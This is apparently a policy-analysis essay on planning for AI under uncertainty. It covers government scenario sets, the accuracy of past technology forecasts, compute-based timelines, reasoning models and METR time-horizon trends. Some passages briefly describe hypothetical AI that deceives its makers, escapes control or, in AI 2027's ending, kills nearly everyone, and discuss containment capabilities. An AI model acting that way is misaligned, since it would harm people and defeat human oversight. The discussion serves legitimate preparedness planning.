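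Each factor has a scale from 1 to 5, so the five worlds are a very small selection from 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. For an earlier set, developed in 2023 with contributions from more than 70 experts, the office combined the two extremes of five factors, which gave 32 combinations. Discarding the incoherent ones left 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) presents the resulting scenarios, which have names such as "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI Disappoints". For the new set, the office added a world in which labour markets adapt and the economy booms, to better balance risks and opportunities.

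The British scenarios all assume that the UK government does nothing new in response to AI. This lets a department add its own policy and ask what would change. The scenarios are therefore not forecasts, since the government presumably will respond. The office also generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but warns that law, cost or public distrust could prevent this.

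*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents scenarios that differ only in what AI can do. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and each case has two variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The paper scores each on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Like the British set, these scenarios come without probabilities. They are more useful than the British set for asking which tasks AI might take over, but they leave out whether employers adopt it and whether countries cooperate.

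The two sets also differ at the low end. The OECD's slowest case is a plateau at about the level AI had reached by October 2025, the cut-off for its evidence. In the British set, even the lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. A ministry deciding whether to rebuild its services around AI that does not exist yet would want to know how the plan fares if progress stops, and it can't use the British scenarios to test that. Another set of scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, also includes a plateau.

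The low end of a range also goes out of date quickly. In the OECD's scenario of slower progress, AI in 2030 handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. The Government Office for Science cites a measurement by the evaluation organisation METR that, by February 2026, leading systems succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. That figure covers only one field and modest reliability, but it is close to part of what the OECD described for 2030. A department that adopted the OECD's range in February 2026 should have raised the low end by now.

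The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers similar paths for AI capability. It focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI and how well safeguards work, without recommending particular policies. Its agreement with the OECD about possible rates of progress is not independent confirmation. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* mentions that the trajectories contributed to the safety report, and Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for their input. The four paths that appear in both publications may therefore reflect one group's view of the range.

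### Using forecasts and signposts

Planners who work with scenarios can still use forecasts. Sarma and colleagues advise using them to choose which scenarios to prepare for, rather than planning around a single date or probability. They favour plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which preparation is inadequate. Language models drafted most of their text, so the advice should be judged on its reasoning alone, which is conventional in defence planning and seems sound.

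For example, an official can plan without deciding whether AGI is more likely to arrive around 2047, the median in a 2023 expert survey, or within one to four years, as some credible forecasters expect. She can ask what her department would do in each case, and which preparations would take too long if it waited for the answer before starting. She needs to start early on new legal powers if they take two years to pass, but retraining can wait for evidence if it can begin within a few months of the first job losses. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to what AI can do and workforce measures to observed effects on jobs, and would continue to invest in innovation whatever people believe about timelines.

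They also want concrete, observable signposts. They suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI systems can complete several-week software projects without help, or if AI carries out more than half of AI research.

Both signposts are better than a vague promise to monitor developments, but people would argue over them. Someone would have to specify whether AI must complete a project half the time or 95% of the time, which are very different standards. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI does, but Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that competition may make the companies reluctant to share the figure. Mengesha and colleagues warn that people who disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed may fail to act at all. Choosing signposts by their value of information is another problem.

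A signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. Suppose an agency needs 18 months to build a team that can shut down a runaway AI system, and its signpost usually appears a year before the team is needed. Even if everyone follows the plan, the team will usually be six months late. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, raters judged that governments would mostly have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what was needed in the scenarios and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62%, compared with 36% for cyberattacks.

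### The trouble with vivid stories

Scenarios can also distort their users' judgement. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which experts worked through possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. After imagining the futures in detail, the experts rated them as more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The flexible thinkers whom Tetlock called foxes had generally been the better forecasters, but the effect was stronger among them because they could imagine how almost anything might happen and so judged too many outcomes likely.

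Someone who gives Quebec's secession from Canada a 20% chance might be asked to consider four separate routes to it. Each sounds possible, so she gives each 10%, and her estimate for secession rises to 40% although she has learned nothing new about Quebec. The 40% may be the better estimate if she overlooked some routes the first time. But if she does the same for the routes by which Canada stays together, her two totals will exceed 100%, so asking her to add them is an easy way to check for inflated estimates.

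A well-told scenario can seem more probable than it is. Robust decision making avoids some of this bias by not asking for probabilities at the start. But someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and a well-told scenario is more likely to be included and can take up most of a meeting. Building the set from combinations of explicitly stated variables gives some protection, because dull combinations are considered on the same terms as exciting ones.

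The best-known AI scenario of recent years, *AI 2027*, is a single detailed story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more of its research. In one of the story's two endings, the company races against China and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI.

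People can check whether a story this specific was right. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the story, and judged that most of the others were on schedule. For instance, the story had coding agents reaching 85% on a standard test of software repair by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was about 81%. Few scenario writers make this many checkable predictions, and the British and OECD sets contain far fewer that anyone could have graded after a year.

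At 65% of the pace, a development that the story places a year after publication would take about 18 months. The AI system that outperforms the best human programmers, which the story dates to March 2027, would arrive around March 2028. These estimates are rough, because progress in the story accelerates as AI takes over the research, so an early delay could grow.

The grades also cover the least dramatic part of the story. Steady improvement in coding agents during 2025 was consistent with many futures, including ones in which AI never deceives its makers or takes over its own development. The authors did not present the story as a middle estimate, and the year in the title did not match every author's prediction. Lifland, one of the authors, had an adjusted median of 2030 for the superhuman programmer, three years later than in the story.

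*AI 2027* is most useful to planners as one difficult test among several. At each step of the scenario, a government can ask who would notice what OpenBrain was doing and who would have the authority to stop it. A plan that works in that scenario might still do badly if progress stalls, or if small companies and criminals have systems as good as OpenBrain's.

### When to stop adding scenarios

Planners can always imagine another future, but Lempert and colleagues recognise that a collection of every imaginable future would support no conclusions, because every plan would fail in at least one of them. They keep only futures consistent with what people know, such as physical laws and well-supported limits on economic growth, and advise leaving doubtful cases in. Planners don't have to decide whether a future has a 2% or a 5% chance, but they still have to judge roughly how likely it is in order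 to decide whether to consider it.

A practical rule is to stop adding scenarios when new ones no longer change the choice. In the health ministry's example, the largest regret of the narrow plan (influenza drugs) was 4 points. With only two plans to compare, a fourth future could reverse the choice of the flexible plan (general capacity) only if the narrow plan beat it by more than 4 points in that future. The ministry can ask its critics to describe a plausible future where that happens, and if nobody can, it has reason to stop.

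When a computer generates the scenarios, the ministry can estimate what share of them would change its choice. If 30 new scenarios drawn at random leave the choice unchanged, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the scenarios its program can generate would change it. That may still be too many if one of them is a catastrophe. The estimate also doesn't cover futures that the program cannot generate, and adding a catch-all hypothesis doesn't solve this, because "something else" is not specific enough to test a plan against.

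The ministry should therefore look for critics with different backgrounds before it stops adding scenarios. Ten influenza specialists could agree that no further scenario would matter, but a coronavirus specialist might quickly change their minds.

### Preparing for damage of any kind

Some preparations are useful even if nobody foresees the particular crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that policymakers should make resilience, or society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, their main approach to AI risk. Their recommendations include stronger defences against cyberattacks, better incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better off after an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary criminal attack or a flood, so its managers do not need to forecast which will happen.

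They contrast this with policies that try to limit powerful AI to a few companies. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce and make society more fragile, because it then depends on a handful of systems and one failure can spread everywhere.

This argument is strong for disasters that most institutions would survive, but weaker for those that would leave nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt, and a planner who agrees will naturally put most of her budget into recovery. One who takes the Take-Off world seriously will also want ways to stop an AI system before it does irreversible damage.

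In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, nine of the 13 capabilities rated were useful in scenarios of global catastrophe short of extinction. The other four were called for only in scenarios that threatened humanity's survival, and all four were forms of containment: cutting off computing power, AI models, their deployment, or the infrastructure they run on. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so a government with ten of them might be little better off than one with none. The ratings are rough and come from a small team, but if they are even roughly right, a government that buys only what helps in most futures will lack the means of containment in the few where it needs them. Having those means is risky in the other futures too, because a power to shut down data centres could be abused even if the crisis never comes.

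## How often past forecasts left out the developments that mattered

How much a government should spend on preparing for surprises depends partly on how often forecasters have missed the developments that mattered. Researchers have reviewed many old technology forecasts, but mostly to see how many came true rather than what they left out.

A panel's hit rate, the share of its forecasts that came true, can be very different from its coverage, the share of the important developments that it forecast. In an invented example, a panel in 1980 lists 20 technologies that it expects by 2010, and 15 of them arrive, so its hit rate is 15/20, or 75%. Historians later list the 30 developments that changed life most in those years. Only ten of them were on the panel's list, so its coverage is 10/30, or 33%. The other five technologies that the panel correctly forecast did not matter much.

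The panel could have improved either score at the expense of the other. If it had listed only its eight safest forecasts, all eight might have come true but covered only five of the 30 important developments. If it had listed 200 technologies, perhaps 60 would have arrived, including 20 of the important ones. Its hit rate would then be 30% and its coverage 67%. The list of eight would look better by hit rate alone, but a ministry that wants to avoid surprises would learn more from the list of 200.

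### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade them from 1 to 5. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 wrong, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, which required an average grade of 2 or lower. This rule was strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 would fail.

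The four forecasts with the best grades were for cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. Those for human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles were among the worst. When Albright grouped the forecasts by field, about 80% of those on computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He suggested that by 1967 computing and communication had been getting steadily better and cheaper for long enough that forecasters could see the trend.

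The economist John Kay adds that trends in other fields would have misled people. Someone in 1966 who projected forward the earlier pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than occurred. Kay thinks electronics is the only field in which she would have expected too little.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. By this they presumably meant probabilities above 83%, not just a good chance. Muehlhauser points to their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which allows probabilities of up to 83%. He also notes that nobody asked other experts about the same hundred innovations in 1967. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 45% was a good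 result.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported a much higher score. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare in about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving most weight to the prevailing view and the best-informed graders. The average was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for forecasts about physical things, such as guns and vehicles.

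Fye and colleagues (2013) had found a much lower success rate. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39% of the technology forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% did at longer horizons.

Much of the gap may come from differences in the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, that means between roughly 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a tested prototype, sold it or used it experimentally by 2020. If the first tested prototype appeared in 2005, the forecast would count as correct under this rule but would fail under Fye and colleagues' rule because it came true too early. Kott and Perconti also gave partial credit and left out statements too vague to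 assess. However, they made some forecasts harder to meet by deleting qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made".

On a third measure, Kott and Perconti found that 72 of the 81 statements, or 89%, had pointed to promising areas of research that were still active. This is weaker evidence of foresight, because the same people can keep research active by continuing to fund it, and both authors held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory.

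Carie Mullins, who had worked on the study by Fye and colleagues, later applied the same 30% rule to a wider collection in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The collection held 761 forecasts from 16 documents, all with horizons of at least ten years. Mullins could check 435 of them, and about 35% of those succeeded. Technology forecasts did slightly better, at 37%, and economic forecasts did worst, at 18%. Of the 32 checked forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, 12 succeeded.

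The success rate hardly varied with the length of the forecast. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years, and 36% beyond that. But the rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a thirty-year forecast a window of 18, so similar success rates mean that the longer forecasts were off by more years.

The results by forecasting method are more relevant to the case for using trends. The table leaves out two small groups, one with seven forecasts and the other with eight.

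| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without measurements | 37 | 41% |
| Computer and economic models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Mullins concludes that forecasts extrapolated from trends were more accurate than forecasts from expert opinion. But it is hard to tell whether the methods or the source documents explain the difference. One NASA report on space supplied 28 of the 80 extrapolations and half of the 38 that succeeded. Without it, extrapolation succeeded 37% of the time, about the same as the models. NASA also had some control over what happened in space. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study.

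RAND's own *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* gives a more favorable account of its experts' forecasts. It lists artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation among many predictions from the 1960s that came true, though one expert had expected people to breed intelligent apes for menial work. This account and Mullins's can both be right, because an article can pick out forecasts that eventually came true, whereas Mullins also checked the dates.

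None of these scores measures how many of the important developments were forecast. The five military sources would still average 0.76 even if none of them had mentioned roadside bombs, which became one of the main killers of American soldiers in Iraq. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that appeared without being forecast. They call this a profound limitation, common in the literature on technology forecasting, and consider a missed technology as serious as a false prediction.

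### The 1937 report

An American government report shows how different the two scores might be for a single forecast. In 1937 a committee under the sociologist William Ogburn produced *Technological Trends and National Policy*, which ran to 450,000 words according to Time's *Whither Technology?* The report singled out 13 inventions that might soon come into wide use and affect society. The 13, listed in Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937), include the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, plastics, the photoelectric cell, television, facsimile transmission, car trailers, helicopters and similar aircraft, petrol made from coal, and crops grown in tanks of nutrient solution.

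This was a good list. By a rough count, ten of the 13 later became common in the United States, though the fax machine took about fifty years. Petrol from coal never did, and prefabricated houses and crops grown without soil found smaller markets than their promoters had hoped. The committee also warned that the cotton picker could displace millions of farm workers in the South, and the machine did replace most hand picking after the Second World War.

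The 13 inventions on the shortlist do not include antibiotics, nuclear energy, the electronic computer, radar or the jet engine, all of which were in use within ten years. But the shortlist covers only inventions close to wide use, and the missing ones could still appear elsewhere in the 450,000-word report. A public lecture, *Surprise and Sociology in Multidisciplinary Sciences*, claims that a report by experts, apparently this one, left out antibiotics and nuclear energy altogether. The lecture doesn't settle the matter, because a speaker arguing that science is surprising will naturally remember the omissions.

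If the lecturer was right, the committee missed penicillin, which it could have read about, and nuclear energy, which was much harder to foresee. Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but the committee's members either did not know of the work or saw no reason to think it would matter. A wider search of medical journals might have helped. In the case of nuclear energy, nobody yet knew that uranium could be split, and Szilard had assigned his chain-reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, but in 1937 there was little evidence to make a committee take the idea seriously.

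Experts may not have been much better than other people at forecasting technology. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

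### Which developments forecasters tend to miss

A few reviews suggest what kinds of development forecasters overlook, though their evidence is less direct than a count of omissions. In *What we got wrong*, the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) reviewed failed predictions and gave six reasons for them, including fear, hope and a habit of assuming that tomorrow will resemble today. It concluded that people find it easier to think up new developments than to anticipate how others will respond to them. Its reasonable examples include Google's smart glasses, which flopped, and text messages, which were developed as a side feature but succeeded immediately.

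But the review deliberately covered only developments that people expected and that failed to happen, so somebody had already thought of each one. These cases can show that people misjudge responses, but they can't show that thinking up new developments is the easier part.

EUISS does mention one omission, claiming that no futurist anticipated the part women would play in the workforce, and suggests this was partly because most futurists were men. The explanation is plausible, but the claim would be very hard to prove, since one forgotten article predicting the change would refute it.

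*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* offers another explanation for such omissions in its study of the breakthroughs selected by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Many of the selections sound like fields of research rather than products. The study argues that people who expect technology to come out of science look at what appears in journals and university departments, so they are less likely to pick new products and services such as smartphones, apps or internet content. A forecaster could correct for this by asking product designers and shopkeepers as well as professors, but this would help only with the kind of omission she already suspects.

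### Why omissions are hard to count

To count the developments that past forecasts left out, a researcher needs both the forecasts and a list of the developments that mattered, which someone has to compile. People will disagree about what belongs on that list, and their answers will change over time. A panel meeting in 2000 would probably have left out research on messenger RNA, which was then obscure but led to COVID-19 vaccines twenty years later.

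The score also depends on how finely the historians divide developments. In the invented example, the panel had forecast ten of 30 important developments, or 33%. If one of those ten was "computer networks" and the historians count email, the web, search engines and online shopping separately, the panel gets credit for 13 of 33, and its coverage rises to 39%. If they instead split a development the panel missed into four, coverage falls to 30%.

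Vague forecasts make it harder to judge what was left out. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of cheap, high-capacity communication mentioned homes, businesses, satellites, lasers and "light pipes". It could be read as foreseeing the internet, or as foreseeing only optical fibre and not what people would send through it. Mullins found that 41% of the checked forecasts needed moderate or a lot of interpretation. For example, the RAND experts of 1964 predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka dated from 1942, so the researchers checking the forecast assumed that they must have misunderstood it.

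A forecaster can also name a development but badly misjudge its size. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites wireless telephony as a technology whose success surprised even some of its promoters. Someone who predicted in 1980 that a few executives would carry telephones would have named the right invention but missed nearly everything that made it important. Whether that counts as an omission depends on how the researcher describes the development in her list.

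The old forecasts that survive are a biased sample. The press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 as highly accurate, but Kott and Perconti know of no systematic scoring of them. People also enjoy collecting absurd mistakes, such as an American engineer's prediction in 1900 that the letters C, X and Q would be gone by 2000, which EUISS repeats. Dull forecasts that were half right are easily lost. Some military forecasts are secret, so researchers who rely on public sources cannot know what those forecasters had thought of.

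Some correct warnings look like mistakes because people acted on them. EUISS gives the example of the computer failures expected on 1 January 2000, which technicians worked to prevent. A scorer who checks only whether the failures happened will count the warning as wrong. A historian listing that year's important developments may leave out the averted failures, so the warning gets no credit for covering an important development either.

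A researcher could avoid some of these problems by having one panel list the important developments before seeing any old forecasts. A second panel could then check whether a fixed set of forecasts mentioned each development, without knowing which ones the first panel considered most important. The panels would need to agree beforehand how specific a mention must be. The result would still depend on judgement, but the first panel could not build its list around the hits or gaps it remembered.

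### What the record means for the four responses

The successes in these studies do little to refute Popper. Lasers, communications satellites and business computers all existed when Kahn and Wiener wrote, and the BBC was already broadcasting television in 1937. The successful forecasts were mostly about how far existing inventions would spread, which Popper's argument allows. Even that was hard to predict. Nuclear explosives also existed in 1967, but they were rarely used for mining. A fairer test of Popper would separately score forecasts of inventions that did not yet exist, which Albright's nine technological fields do not separate out.

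Forecasts about information technology did best in two separate studies, which is more encouraging for people who extrapolate trends, but this doesn't show that they would have known in advance to favour that field. By 1967 passenger travel had also become much faster, and a forecaster who trusted both trends equally would have been right about computers and wrong about supersonic airliners. A forecaster can also correctly predict every technology in a fast-moving field and still miss how people use them.

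Anyone who wants to reserve probability for unconceived developments needs to know coverage, the share of important developments that past forecasts included, and that figure is missing. The hit rate can't replace it. Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations were not mutually exclusive. Home satellite broadcasts, for example, could arrive whether or not anyone learned to hibernate. The 55 failures therefore don't mean that unlisted inventions took their place, or that Kahn and Wiener should have reserved 55% for "something else". The failures show that they should have given most of their innovations lower probabilities, but not how many other developments they should have expected.

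Hit rates are also a poor test of scenario planning. The 30% success rate for gaming and scenarios comes from treating parts of them as predictions, but scenarios that contradict one another are bound to include many things that never happen. A planner needs to know whether at least one scenario included the development that mattered. The panel with 200 technologies on its list would have spent time on 140 that never arrived. That would waste a lot of effort if each technology needed a research programme, but little if each needed only an afternoon's discussion. Kott and Perconti warn that an army that misses a critical technology could face a catastrophic surprise from an enemy that has developed it.

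## Which AI trends gave warning of what came

Forecasts of AI are easier to check than Kahn and Wiener's, because many AI forecasters named the trend they relied on and gave figures for dates only a few years away. For each trend, we can compare what people expected with what happened and look for what they missed because they were watching it.

### Tasks that a programmer can specify

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated which American jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a programmer has to write rules for every situation the computer might meet, so computers would do best on problems that people can specify and where success is easy to measure. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives this as an example of the common mistake of assuming that AI will next do well at tasks resembling the ones it can already do.

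Deep learning removed the need to write out the rules. A deep learning system contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training changes them gradually until the system's output fits the examples. Programs now summarise letters well, although nobody has ever written down all the steps for doing so.

Forecasters then made a similar mistake about deep learning itself. From 2012 to 2019, most of its successes came from training on labelled examples, such as photographs tagged "cat" or "dog". An influential book described AI systems as "prediction machines" that would lower the cost of prediction. Erdil thinks generative AI refuted this. The description still holds in a literal sense, since a chatbot works by predicting the next word, but a manager who followed the book would have looked for uses in forecasting sales or detecting fraud and would have had no reason to expect a program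 that writes software.

In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do. It left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out to Erdil in 2025. Ng was describing the present, not making a forecast, but anyone who made one by simply extending his table would have missed these abilities.

Erdil concludes that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, and badly for tasks it can't do at all. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come in 20 years towards human abilities. Extrapolating from their answers put human-level AI a century or more away. More recently, Acemoglu estimated AI's economic effects over ten years. He took about 20% of tasks as exposed to language models and 23% of those as worth automating, which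 comes to 4.6% of tasks and less than 1% of extra output. Erdil considers this reasonable for better versions of existing language models, but it leaves out every task those models could not yet do.

Frey and Osborne were still half right. Programmers no longer have to specify how to solve a problem, but since 2024 AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They had identified this feature of tasks as important, though they did not foresee why it would matter.

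### Computing power and the biological anchors

Erdil proposes instead to judge how hard a task is by the resources a human brain uses to do it. Cotra had published the most detailed estimate of this kind in 2020, in a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The table lists her six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors, and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | What training has to match | Weight |
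|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
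| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's figure for evolution was about 10⁴¹, 17 powers of ten higher. The network anchors lie between these two figures. They rise with the delay before feedback, because a system that gets feedback only after a week needs far more computation for each lesson.

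Cotra then projected the price of computation, the efficiency of algorithms, and the amount a developer would spend on a single system. From these she calculated how much computation a developer could afford in each year. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the probability that it would require no more computation than that, which gave her a median of about 2050.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that how much computation the brain uses doesn't necessarily show how much a very differently designed machine would use. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and predicted human-level AI in about 2010.

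In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance of it by 2030. This was partly because she had lowered her threshold. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and much of that research is programming, which gives quick feedback. She could not have worked out which tasks mattered from trends in computing power.

Cotra had also assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two or three years as algorithms improved. In 2024 Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months since 2012. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed about fivefold, while halving every eight months cuts it about 500-fold. Even at the slow end of Epoch's range, 14 months, the cut is 35-fold. This efficiency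 trend turned out to matter at least as much as the questions about brains and evolution that most of the published disagreement had been about.

Erdil reuses the method in a shorter form. He notes that the largest training runs had recently passed 10²⁴ operations, so developers could match the computation of a human lifetime and mainly lacked algorithms as good as the brain's. He supposes that finding them will take between 10³⁰ operations, perhaps what the field has already used, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. If each tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding them by then. He halves this to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit, but unlike Hanson, Erdil does not treat what AI can't yet do as out of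 reach.

### Where reasoning models came from

None of Cotra's anchors describes a system that gives better answers when it works longer on each question. OpenAI released such a system, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and it was the first widely used reasoning model.

A language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, which is called pretraining. A reasoning model then goes through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. It writes many attempts at a maths or programming problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The trained model may write thousands of words of working before it answers a question. This takes extra computation for each answer, and up to a point the results improve as the working gets longer. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12% of the problems on a qualifying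 exam for the American mathematical olympiad, and that its reasoning model o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

Specialists already knew most of the ingredients. OpenAI researchers found in 2021 that generating many answers to school maths problems, and choosing among them with a second program, helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. That year Andy Jones showed that a board-game program can make up for less training by searching longer during play. Google researchers showed in 2022 that large language models do better at maths if they write out their steps. Noam Brown, whose poker programs had played far better when given more time to compute, joined OpenAI in 2023 and said publicly that he wanted to make such methods general. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted that models would soon use far more computation on each problem.

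Reasoning models could therefore have been predicted before anyone built them, unlike the inventions MacIntyre described. Most people who forecast from training computation left them out, although they could have read about the ingredients. This omission was closer to dismissing a known trend than to unawareness.

Knowing about reinforcement learning was not enough to predict how much it would help. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly compelling arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress that year. If so, AI might have been completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. GPT-5, released that month, could complete tasks of a little over two hours at that success rate. Greenblatt judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

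A forecaster who watched only pretraining would have made a much worse mistake in the other direction. In 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The figures call for some caution because models divide text into units differently and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of data.

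### Did the trend break?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to track progress over a longer period than any one benchmark can cover. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration.

A forecaster who extended the old trend of 8 points a year would have guessed much too low. The best model in April 2024, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 127. At 8 points a year, the best score would have been 140 in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. The old trend would not have reached 154 until August 2027.

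METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than index points. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over each one. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

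In its original paper, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and got doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are close to four months, the figure that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for the chart before METR's November update. In that update, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

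Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, it would reach 3.4 hours a year later, but the best model of February 2026 reached about 12. METR had noted from the start that the pace might have quickened in 2024. Doubling every four months gives 8 hours, which is much closer. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, but here including the older data made the forecast worse.

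The best evidence that reasoning models caused the change comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data from each of four measures and checked which best predicted the later data. On three measures, the best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these. We should therefore expect no acceleration on WeirdML if reinforcement learning was responsible for the change, though the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

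There is also a case that the trend never broke. Epoch's index sped up in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, but this may be an artefact of the method. Epoch AI acknowledges that it looks for a single breakpoint, when real accelerations may be gradual. The forum post *General capability* objects that the index, like IQ, has no natural scale. A rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same improvement as one from 85 to 100, so the faster gain in points per year may partly reflect how Epoch built the scale.

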